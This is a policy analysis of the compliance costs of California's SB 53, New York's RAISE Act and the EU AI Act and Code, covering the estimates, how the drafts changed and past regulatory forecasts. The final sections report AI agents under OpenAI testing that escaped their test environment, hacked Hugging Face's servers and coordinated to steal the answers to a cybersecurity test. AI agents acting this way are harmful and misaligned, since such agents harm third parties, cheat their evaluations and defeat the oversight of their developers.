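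The gaps don't show that the official estimates were too low, because neither number is a measurement. The gaps would look the same if the officials were right and the models' estimates were too high. A proper test would use a rule whose costs companies have since recorded, preferably one too recent for the outcome to be in the models' training data. The models' estimates also weren't consistently higher than the official ones. ChatGPT's range for the risk assessment was 90 to 250 hours, which included the official figure, and its first-year range for a rule on automated decisions was 80 to 300 hours, against an official 240 to 360. Even where the models' estimates agree, the models were probably trained on much of the same text, including years of complaints about red tape, so three similar answers are weaker evidence than three independent ones. Rinehart was fairly open about this, calling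 the estimates "heroic" and useful as a gut check.

He also argued that the RAISE Act could prove unpredictable in practice, because even sophisticated models' estimates of its cost did not converge. The draft's wording gives this some support, since it banned "unreasonably" risky releases and two lawyers could easily disagree about how much testing that requires. But the spread could also come from different assumptions about the company, such as whether it already has a large safety team or is starting from nothing. In that case, a clearer statute would not remove the uncertainty.

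### Compliance as a share of the cost of a model

In December 2023, as EU negotiators were settling the AI Act, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 1.34% for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, wanted stricter binding rules than those then under negotiation, so it had as much reason to produce a low estimate as the trade groups had to produce a high one.

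The Future Society's estimate covers Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, the most demanding version then under consideration. That article required developers to assess and reduce risks with the help of independent experts, write extensive documentation and run a quality management system (internal procedures for checking that the company follows its own rules). The final Act is different, so the figures are a forecast for a text that never became law. The organization counted no models trained with 10^26 FLOP at the time, so its estimate for models of that size was an extrapolation.

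The Future Society published its components, so anyone can rebuild the totals:

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal evaluations** | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| **External evaluations** | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| **Documentation and quality management** | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total** | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| **Investment in the model** | €60.7 million | €1,993 million |
| **Compliance as a share of investment** | 1.36% | 0.07% |

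The sum for the smaller model is 1.36%, but The Future Society reported 1.34%, apparently because it added percentages that it had already rounded down.

The Future Society estimated the cost of internal evaluations for the smaller model by assuming that they would require five extra employees for three months. Three are legal and operations staff paid €200,000 a year, and two are specialist researchers paid €424,906, the top salary in an Anthropic job advertisement. The Future Society assumed that the work takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in training computation, so the team for the largest model works for a little over five months.

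For the external evaluations, it assumed outside experts at $3,000 a day for ten days a month, a flat fee of €30,000, and one and a half company employees to help them. It also assumed that evaluating a 10^24 FLOP model takes one month and has a 10% chance of ending in failure, in which case the company pays for a second evaluation. For a 10^26 FLOP model, it assumed three months and a 90% chance of failure.

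For the documentation item, The Future Society used figures from the European Commission's earlier work on high-risk AI systems rather than from AI developers: €30,000 for technical documents and €330,000 for a quality management system. High-risk systems are a different category, but The Future Society assumed that the differences would cancel out. The documentation item makes up 44% of the total for the smaller model.

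The team of five is the most doubtful of these assumptions. The Future Society reasoned that the companies already tested their models adversarially and that only work beyond this should count. This is the right way to define an incremental cost, but The Future Society gave no data on how many more people such a law would require, and a company that has to defend its tests to a regulator might want far more than five.

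If the law required fifty people for a full year, at the same mix of salaries, compliance would cost about €15 million. That is still only 0.8% of the investment in the 10^26 model, so The Future Society's conclusion that compliance costs are negligible would hold for the very largest models even if its main assumption were wrong by a factor of more than twenty. For smaller models, the conclusion depends much more on that assumption. Compliance's share of the investment rises from 0.42% to 6.4% for a 10^25 model, the size at which the final Act's heavier duties normally begin, and reaches 25% for a 10^24 model.

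The percentages also depend on how much developers are assumed to invest in each model. The Future Society charged the full price of the chips to a single model, on the grounds that developers are limited by the capital they can raise. But companies use their chips for more than one model, and spreading the price over four would raise compliance's share of investment in the largest model from 0.07% to 0.26%, which is still small. The Future Society also assumed that labour cost €41 million for every model, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. A start-up training a 10^24 FLOP model might spend a tenth of that, in which case compliance would cost 3.5% of its investment.

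The Future Society left the cost of delay out of its estimate. It assumed that nine in ten of the largest models would fail their first external evaluation, but it counted only the cost of repeating the evaluation, not the cost of the extra months before launch. For a company earning $500 million a year, losing 5% of one month's revenue would cost about $2 million, more than the entire €1.4 million estimate. Whether a failed evaluation would delay a launch depends on the law's details, but if it did, the delay would probably be the largest cost.

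### Where 17% and €400,000 come from

Two larger estimates have circulated since 2021, one that the AI Act adds 17% to the cost of developing AI and another that compliance costs €400,000. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) used both to explain why companies might look for loopholes, and applied the €400,000 to "some AI systems and models". *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, January 2026) used them again. Both papers present the numbers as maximums. Neither number is an estimate of what it costs to regulate a frontier model, though readers could take it for one.

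Both estimates go back to Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the European Commission in late 2020. The estimates cover high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what a product is for, such as deciding which students a school admits. They don't cover the duties on general-purpose models, which apply whatever people use the model for and entered the negotiations later.

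The Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, used the 17% figure to estimate the AI Act's total cost. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that the costs would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS publicly corrected this use of its study. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) explained that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of all AI systems, and only to companies that met none of the requirements in their normal business. The Center had apparently multiplied the 17% by all AI investment in Europe. If so, counting only a tenth of that investment reduces the estimate from €31 billion to about €3 billion, before subtracting the cost of anything companies already do.

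The €400,000 figure has a similar origin. Mueller said that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to that amount for one high-risk product, and that this would consume about 40% of its profits. According to CEPS, the study had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and the Center had probably added the €330,000 and the €71,400. A company that already has such a system would not pay the full amount, and one that builds it for a first product would pay less for the second.

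In an exchange in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended the number, saying that it properly included the quality management system. Commission staff replied that their impact assessment had left it out because most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be misleading. The two sides disagreed about how many companies would have to buy a system because of the law, not about its price, and Mueller had a point that small firms new to regulated markets often lack one. In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson responded to the Center, which they called a high-profile US lobbyist, and also criticised the Commission's analysis.

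None of this helps to estimate the cost of complying with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Code. Companies do not yet have to bear the costs that the study tried to estimate, because the high-risk rules have been postponed.

### Official estimates for comparable duties

Governments have produced few cost estimates that bear directly on frontier developers. The closest is for a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. It would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the department every quarter and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days, a duty somewhat like SB 53's regular summaries of internal risk. As Rinehart reported, the department expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and to require a total of 5,000 hours of work a year.

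Dividing the 5,000 hours among all 15 companies gives 333 hours each, or about $67,000 at $200 an hour. This is the lowest possible average; if the same hours fell on only five companies, each would need 1,000. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all objected that the total was far too low. An executive at Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency and is not an obvious candidate for the rule, told a trade publication that compliance could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year, roughly nine to twelve times the $67,000 figure. When Rinehart asked the three chatbots about the rule, their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

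Official estimates of compliance hours can be wrong by large amounts. Rinehart cited a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 such estimates. The office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often rely on an analyst's personal judgement and have little process for checking their estimates after companies start filing.

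The official figures for SB 53 concern the state's own budget. An Assembly fiscal analysis of the July 2025 text, published by the California Legislature, estimated the cost to the state's Department of Justice as "likely in the low millions of dollars annually". That estimate predates the amendments of 5 September and does not cover what developers would spend. It is still higher than any of the chatbot estimates of a single company's spending on the RAISE Act, at $200 an hour. The bills and the tasks differ, but a state cost of millions a year might suggest that each company would need more than one employee for compliance.

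### How earlier forecasts turned out

For other kinds of regulation, economists have compared cost estimates made before a rule took effect (*ex ante*) with estimates made from the record afterwards (*ex post*). Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, did this for 28 rules, most of them American and concerned with pollution or workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for three.

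Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) described their procedure in a working paper on an earlier set of 25 rules. They searched the literature and consulted more than 50 experts to find cases. They included a rule only if a regulatory agency with real expertise had forecast its cost and someone, usually an independent researcher, had later studied the outcome in detail. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's own margin of error or within 25% of its single best estimate.

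Some estimates were far too high. Before the government limited hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, in cattle, analysts expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices and destroyed three. Controlling vinyl chloride in factories cost about a quarter of the forecast or less, partly because the industry began using a new process within a year of the rule.

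Inventions like these are the best-known reason for overestimates, since an agency can only price the methods it knows about. But the economists found another reason. For rules from the two main federal agencies, the forecast cost of each unit of pollution removed was too low about as often as it was too high. Total costs came in below forecast largely because the rules removed less pollution than expected, sometimes because companies failed to comply. Spending to control emissions from coke ovens, for example, fell far short of the prediction mainly because many plants did not comply. Low spending under SB 53 could likewise mean either that compliance was cheap or that companies did not comply.

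The way agencies prepare estimates also pushes them upwards. Agencies that expect a lawsuit sometimes estimate the most a rule could cost instead of the most likely cost. They often soften a rule late in the process without updating the estimate, and both state AI bills became milder after critics had forecast their effects. Finally, overestimates tend to go uncorrected because nobody with money at stake has a reason to point them out. Affected companies do complain when an estimate is too low, as the three business groups did about the 5,000-hour estimate.

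It is uncertain how far this history applies to AI laws. Harrington and colleagues assessed only forecasts by regulators and excluded those by industry, while Rinehart and The Future Society are neither regulators nor part of industry. (They do cite a 1980 consultancy study in which industry's overestimates were somewhat larger than the government's.) Their sample also leans towards rules that work through markets, such as tradable pollution permits, because such rules leave better data. Forecasts for these rules were consistently too high, and the economists worried that this tilted the result. The work of complying also differs. A company can invent a cheaper filter to meet a pollution rule, but much of the cost of a frontier AI law is the time of lawyers and researchers, which falls mainly when they can reuse documents from the previous year or from another state. The history gives some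 reason, but not a strong one, to expect the direct costs of these laws to come in at or below a careful forecast.

### Products that never launch

All of this concerns direct costs. Harrington and colleagues left out discouraged investment, slower innovation and managers' lost time because almost nobody can measure them for a single rule. They cited economic models in which the long-run cost of regulation to society exceeds direct spending by 30% to 50%, but nobody has checked such models against real outcomes. The Congressional Research Service's *Methods of Estimating the Total Cost of Federal Regulations* warns that adding up agencies' estimates rule by rule probably understates the total cost for similar reasons. The €31 billion forecast was inflated in one respect, but it also excluded deterred investment and the emigration of entrepreneurs, as ITIF (2021) noted.

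The best-known attempt to count the products missing because of a law concerns Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared then fell by 47.2%.

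Janßen and colleagues explain the two drops differently. The developer of an existing app knows what it earns, and withdraws it if the remaining revenue will not cover the cost of compliance. The developer of a new app cannot know in advance whether it will succeed. A higher fixed cost leads developers to abandon ideas that look marginal, including some that would have succeeded. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which fits this explanation. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that in the long run consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

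Kollnig and Binns (2022) argued in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that these very large effects are probably overestimated. The study by Janßen and colleagues has no control group of similar apps to which the law did not apply, and it does not account for apps that Google itself removed. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at around the same time, and Apple's store saw no comparable drop even though the same law applied there. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps are hard to find, since the GDPR covers anyone who handles Europeans' data, wherever they are based.

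The Apple comparison seriously weakens the claim that the law removed a third of all apps. It does less to weaken another piece of evidence, a survey of 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had developed. Google's clear-out cannot explain apps that developers withdrew themselves or never submitted. Developers may exaggerate when asked about regulation, but the survey also missed those who had already quit the business. It seems likely that the GDPR reduced the number of apps on the market, and that nobody knows by how much.

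Johnson's *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* reviews studies of the GDPR and finds that most document harm to companies, including to competition and innovation. It also finds some real improvements in privacy, and identifies the lack of a good control group as a problem across the field.

Cost estimates tend to miss the companies a law deters from entering the market, because estimators can only ask the companies that went ahead. If ten small companies consider training a model under a new law, two might decide that the paperwork makes it not worthwhile, while the other eight spend €100,000 each on compliance. A later survey would record eight companies and €800,000 in spending. If the eight found a cheaper way to comply, the survey would show that the forecast was too high, but it would still omit the two models that were never trained. A law's total cost can therefore exceed the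 forecast even when its direct costs fall below it.

But this mechanism only works when the fixed cost decides whether a company goes ahead. The GDPR applied to hobbyists whose apps earned almost nothing, whereas the companies that bear the state laws' heavier duties are unlikely to abandon a model over a few hundred thousand dollars. A growing company has little reason to stay below the revenue threshold to save that much, unless it fears delays or fines much more than the paperwork. The EU's lower tier is more likely to deter new developers, because a small developer there has to do the paperwork before it knows whether anyone will use its model. None of the estimates above covers the cost of that tier's lighter duties.

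## How far did the laws change before they were adopted?

Rinehart and The Future Society both estimated the costs of drafts, and many of the forecasts without numbers were also about drafts. Legislators in California and New York removed most of the provisions that critics had called expensive, and the drafters of the EU's Code also made concessions.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) lists three of the bill's most disputed provisions: new liability for developers whose models caused or enabled critical harm, a "full shutdown" capability, and a duty on cloud companies to monitor what their customers were training. The shutdown duty would have been hardest on open-source developers, who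 can't switch off copies that others have downloaded. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that developers would also have needed the shutdown capability and written safety protocols before they started training. They would therefore have paid for compliance before knowing how well the model worked.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main complaint was that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, though he also mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

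Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no shutdown duty, no cloud monitoring and no ban on releases. On 16 July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee added annual third-party audits over renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). According to the committee's July analysis, the audits would start only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Amendments on 5 September removed the audit clause. SB 53 would not yet have required any audits, so the clause's removal can't explain low costs in 2026.

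Other September amendments affect the first year's costs more directly. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use instead of publishing the assessments. The July version of the bill counted any theft of model weights as a critical safety incident, but the signed law counts it only if someone dies or is injured. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

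A few changes made the bill broader. They lowered the cutoff for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and they gave some light duties to developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July amendments had left out.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 after the July 2025 hearing | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown capability** | Required | Developer discloses whether it has one | No duty |
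| **Ban on unreasonably risky releases** | Yes | No | No |
| **Third-party audit** | Annual | Annual from 2030 | None |
| **Incident deadline** | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

Ten percent of the training cost would have been about $10 million for the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. However, SB 1047's penalties would have applied only when a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat, whereas a company can incur SB 53's smaller fine by failing to publish a document. The business groups' complaint about paperwork errors is therefore about SB 53 itself rather than carried over from the debate over SB 1047.

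### The three texts of the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act changed twice, once before the legislature voted and once after. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* required an annual independent audit and protected whistleblowers. Legislators dropped both provisions before they passed the bill in June. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, the Washington think tank CSIS attributes the loss of the audit to "fierce opposition."

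| | March 2025 | June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the main duties** | Developers with over $100 million in total spending on computation for frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| **Ban on unreasonably risky releases** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Annual audit** | Yes | No | No |
| **Distilled models** | Included at any cost | Included above $5 million | No clause |
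| **What triggers a 72-hour report** | Evidence of increased risk | Evidence of increased risk | In most cases, actual harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | 5% of the cost of computation, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Registration, fee and rulemaking** | No | No | Yes |

The June vote replaced maximum fines of 5% and 15% of a developer's spending on computation with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. This raised the maximum fines for developers that had spent less than $200 million on computation and lowered them for those that had spent more. A company just over the $100 million threshold faced about twice the maximum fine in June that it had faced in March.

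The distillation clause mattered less than the American Innovators Network suggested. The New York State Senate's June text counted distilled models costing more than $5 million as frontier models, but its duties fell only on developers that had also spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models. A start-up that distilled a single model for $6 million would have had no duties, and it would have needed 17 such models to pass the $100 million threshold. That threshold also limits what the state lost by dropping the clause. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes an unnamed source who said the change let China "off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trains models by distillation, but the duties would have applied to DeepSeek only if it had also spent more than $100 million.

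Governor Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine quoted it. In December 2025, according to Lapowsky, she proposed replacing the whole text with SB 53's wording, almost verbatim, and capping fines at $1 million. She signed the June text on 19 December only after legislators had agreed to replace it. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed the June text and moved the start date from 90 days after signing to 1 January 2027. Legislators kept a little of what she had wanted to remove, including the higher fine for repeat violations.

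The release ban was probably the most expensive provision to be removed, because a cautious company might have delayed a launch for months to be sure it could defend its judgement. A weaker form of the ban remains in the requirement that large developers follow their own safety frameworks.

The final act still sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting, but fewer incidents trigger it. The June text would have required a report when a theft of model weights clearly increased the risk of critical harm, whereas the final act requires one only if the theft results in death or injury. Lapowsky described the new wording as requiring reports only after harm has occurred, which is right except for the clause on models that deceive their developers.

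Summaries from the weeks around the signing are unreliable because several texts were in circulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* combined the negotiated fines of $1 million and $3 million with the June text's spending threshold and an annual audit that legislators had deleted before the June vote. A company budgeting from that summary would have planned for an audit that no adopted version of the act requires. The California committee made a similar error in September 2025, when it said the RAISE Act had whistleblower protections that the June text lacked. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide to SB 53 says the law protects contractors, but the September amendments had removed that protection.

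### The Code's three drafts and final text

Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the EU's Code, which went through three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared the four versions in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, and found that copyright and safety were the most contentious subjects.

The argument over safety was about which risks a company must assess. The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second split risks into two tiers. The upper tier included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, while threats to infrastructure, public security and fundamental rights became "additional risks for consideration". Critics said this made large-scale discrimination an optional concern and contradicted the Act. The third draft kept the lower tier under an even more tentative name. The final text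 abolished the tiers and requires signatories to analyse systematically whether other risks, such as major accidents or damage to mental health, are systemic. This could easily require more work than the third draft did.

The third draft made significant concessions to developers on copyright. The final text's restrictions on collecting data mostly cover web crawling and leave out other sources, such as data that people generate on a company's own platform.

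The drafters also removed adequacy assessments, formal checks on whether a company's safety measures were sufficient. Torchio and Goodger list whistleblower protection as another deletion, but CSIS counts the Code among the frameworks that include it, so the drafters probably reduced it rather than removed it. They kept independent evaluation of the riskiest models but exempted models that are similarly safe to ones that already comply.

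Companies, especially foreign ones, opposed strict rules on both subjects and repeatedly threatened not to sign the Code. US administration officials also tried to influence the text. In April, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that companies had privileged access to the Commission through meetings and dedicated workshops. Rights holders and civil society groups complained that the final Code still gave developers too much freedom to decide how to comply, while some experts objected that it required more than the Act itself.

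### Testing forecasts about abandoned drafts

Suppose critics predict that a draft law would cost a company $10 million a year, including $8 million for audits and delayed launches. Legislators then remove the audits and the release ban, and the company spends $2 million. The critics' forecast may have been accurate, or the draft may have been going to cost only $3 million. The company could end up spending $2 million in either case, so its spending cannot show whether the forecast for the draft was accurate.

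CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. The existing laws are therefore a skewed sample, selected partly for their light compliance burden. This is true whether or not lobbying caused the selection. The evidence on lobbying in New York is mixed. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that an industry-funded political group had scared Hochul, but her spokesperson said that donations had no influence, and her proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had asked.

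Supporters also made forecasts about drafts that later changed. When the RAISE Act was still an early draft, Alex Bores predicted that it would require few changes, so low costs under the amended act would not prove him right.

Some critics repeated their forecasts for the final text, or something very close to it, so those forecasts can be tested against the adopted law. In a letter about the 5 September version of SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but still called the fine excessive, after legislators had cut it by nine-tenths. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also remained registered opponents, though the committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network made their predictions about squeezed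 start-ups and 50 sets of rules after Newsom had signed the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz made much the same prediction about SB 53 as it had about the far stricter SB 1047. A good record for SB 53 would be direct evidence against the later prediction and some reason to doubt the earlier one.

Low costs under SB 53 don't contradict OpenAI and Meta, which opposed SB 1047 but welcomed SB 53. However, they welcomed it only after Newsom had signed it, when they had little to gain by complaining. Before the signing, Anthropic's letter of support contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. In Europe, most Western developers supported the final Code or said they would, according to Torchio and Goodger, after companies had threatened for months to stay out.

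The harshest forecasts for New York came from the campaign against the June text. Leading the Future, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was still running an advertisement against the RAISE Act in December 2025, when Hochul was already rewriting it. In the advertisement, the group claimed that the act would help create a patchwork of rules that "would crush innovation". Costs under the amended version will fairly test that claim only if the group repeats it about that version.

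Some of the abandoned provisions may still be tested elsewhere. The EU's Code includes independent evaluation and a release condition close to the one New York dropped, and Illinois has since enacted the audit duty that both California and New York dropped.

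## What has complying with California's law cost?

Because SB 53 does not make developers report their compliance spending, any figure for the law's first year is an inference, not a measurement.

Securities filings may not show what compliance costs, because listed companies have to disclose only what matters to investors. A compliance team costing $5 million a year would take up about 0.001% of revenue at a company that earns $400 billion, so even a fairly large team might never appear in the biggest developers' accounts. Counts of compliance staff are a more direct measure, but the same lawyers often also work on the EU's Code and on privacy law. Legislative analysts expected the state's costs to reach the low millions of dollars a year, but those costs reflect the workload of officials, not companies. Penalties capture only the breaches that someone detects and proves.

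The most useful proxy is the overlap between what SB 53 requires and what companies did before it.

### What companies already had

By December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, twelve AI companies had published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. They published them after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and no California law required them to. Two studies with the same lead author indicate how much these companies had already promised.

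In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for company precedents for each measure in the safety chapter of the EU Code's third draft. They searched frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures in the chapter's 16 commitments, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

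The Code's safety chapter is more demanding than SB 53, so companies had probably anticipated an even larger share of California's requirements. But five of more than a dozen companies is a minority, and it may not be the same five for each measure. A company could have precedents for half of the measures and still have to start from nothing on the rest. A public document also does not prove that a company follows the practices it describes, and the researchers did not try to assess legal compliance.

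The other study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which it based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

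| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk governance** | 20% | 75% |
| **Risk treatment** | 21% | 54% |
| **Risk identification** | 16% | 47% |
| **Risk analysis and evaluation** | 17% | 39% |

These low scores do not imply that complying with SB 53 is expensive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that scored 18% against the nuclear industry's standards could therefore comply without changing its practices, as long as it covered the ten topics honestly.

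The gaps affect cost where the law covers a topic that a company had never written about, and governance is likely one such topic. The law firm ZwillGen lists internal governance controls among the subjects a framework must cover, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. SB 53 appears to allow a company to fill such a gap either by writing a paragraph about an existing committee, which takes a lawyer a few hours, or by hiring a risk officer, whose salary it would pay every year.

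### What the law added

Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 around the time the law took effect, although it already had a voluntary one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Maintaining two documents costs more than maintaining one, but it may also limit legal risk, because the company can make more ambitious promises in the voluntary document without potentially violating the law if it fails to keep them.

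The duty to justify changes addresses a problem with the voluntary frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that without change logs outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. OpenAI may soon have to publish and justify a substantial revision. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules after its models escaped from a test environment.

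The law also added a requirement to send summaries of internal-use risk assessments. Cal OES, the state emergency office, repeats the statute's default schedule of one every three months on its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A company on that schedule would have sent about three in the law's first eleven months.

The transparency report for each new model probably added the least to compliance costs, because developers can use the system cards or model cards that many of them already published. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but someone has to decide what to redact. Lawyers also have more reason to check a document that researchers might once have released without legal review.

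*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The change reduces both the number of employees a company has to notify of their rights and the chance that regulators will hear of a breach.

### A rough estimate of the incremental cost

Suppose a compliance lawyer costs a company $250,000 a year and a safety researcher costs $500,000. A company that already had a framework, model cards and a testing team might need two more lawyers and a quarter of one researcher's time, or $625,000 a year. A company with none of these might need five lawyers and five researchers, or $3.75 million a year, six times as much.

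| | Company with an existing programme | Company starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Added cost per year** | $625,000 | $3.75 million |
| **Share of $500 million revenue** | 0.13% | 0.75% |
| **Share of $20 billion revenue** | 0.003% | 0.02% |

These staffing levels are guesses, and the real ones could easily be several times higher. If the first company needed ten times as many people, it would pay $6.25 million. That would be 0.03% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 1.25% for the smallest company that bears the heavier duties, enough for its managers to notice. The $625,000 estimate is slightly above the first-year range that language models gave Will Rinehart for an early draft of the RAISE Act, but that range supports it only weakly, because both start from guesses about labour.

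Delayed releases could change the estimate more than any error in staffing. SB 53 does not impose a waiting period before a release, but a company that has promised certain tests in its framework may have to delay a model until it finishes them. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue lost 5% of one month's sales to such a delay, it would lose about $83 million, more than a hundred times the lower estimate of annual compliance costs.

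### Breaking one's own framework

Overlap reduces the work of complying, but a company can still face penalties if it breaks its own framework, and more detailed commitments give it more ways to break the law. According to ZwillGen, large frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage them, or whether they follow their framework.

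This gives companies a reason to stay vague, and most already were. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as important as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise this vague. But the researchers noted that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, which probably adds to companies' legal bills.

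In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards meant to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, but the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance.

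The campaign group's allegation is unproven, and outsiders can compare published documents but cannot see what a company did internally. The case still illustrates the incentives. If OpenAI had decided that its framework required the safeguards, it would have had to build them first or delay the model. A single $1 million fine might cost it less than a few days of delay, so the fine alone would not deter a large company. The risk of several violations at once, and of a public finding that it broke its own commitments, might deter one.

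The complaint concerns missing safeguards, which are much more serious than the paperwork errors that business groups had feared.

### Incidents outside the reporting duty

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and then attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack.

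OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly, but SB 53 did not require the company to report it to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

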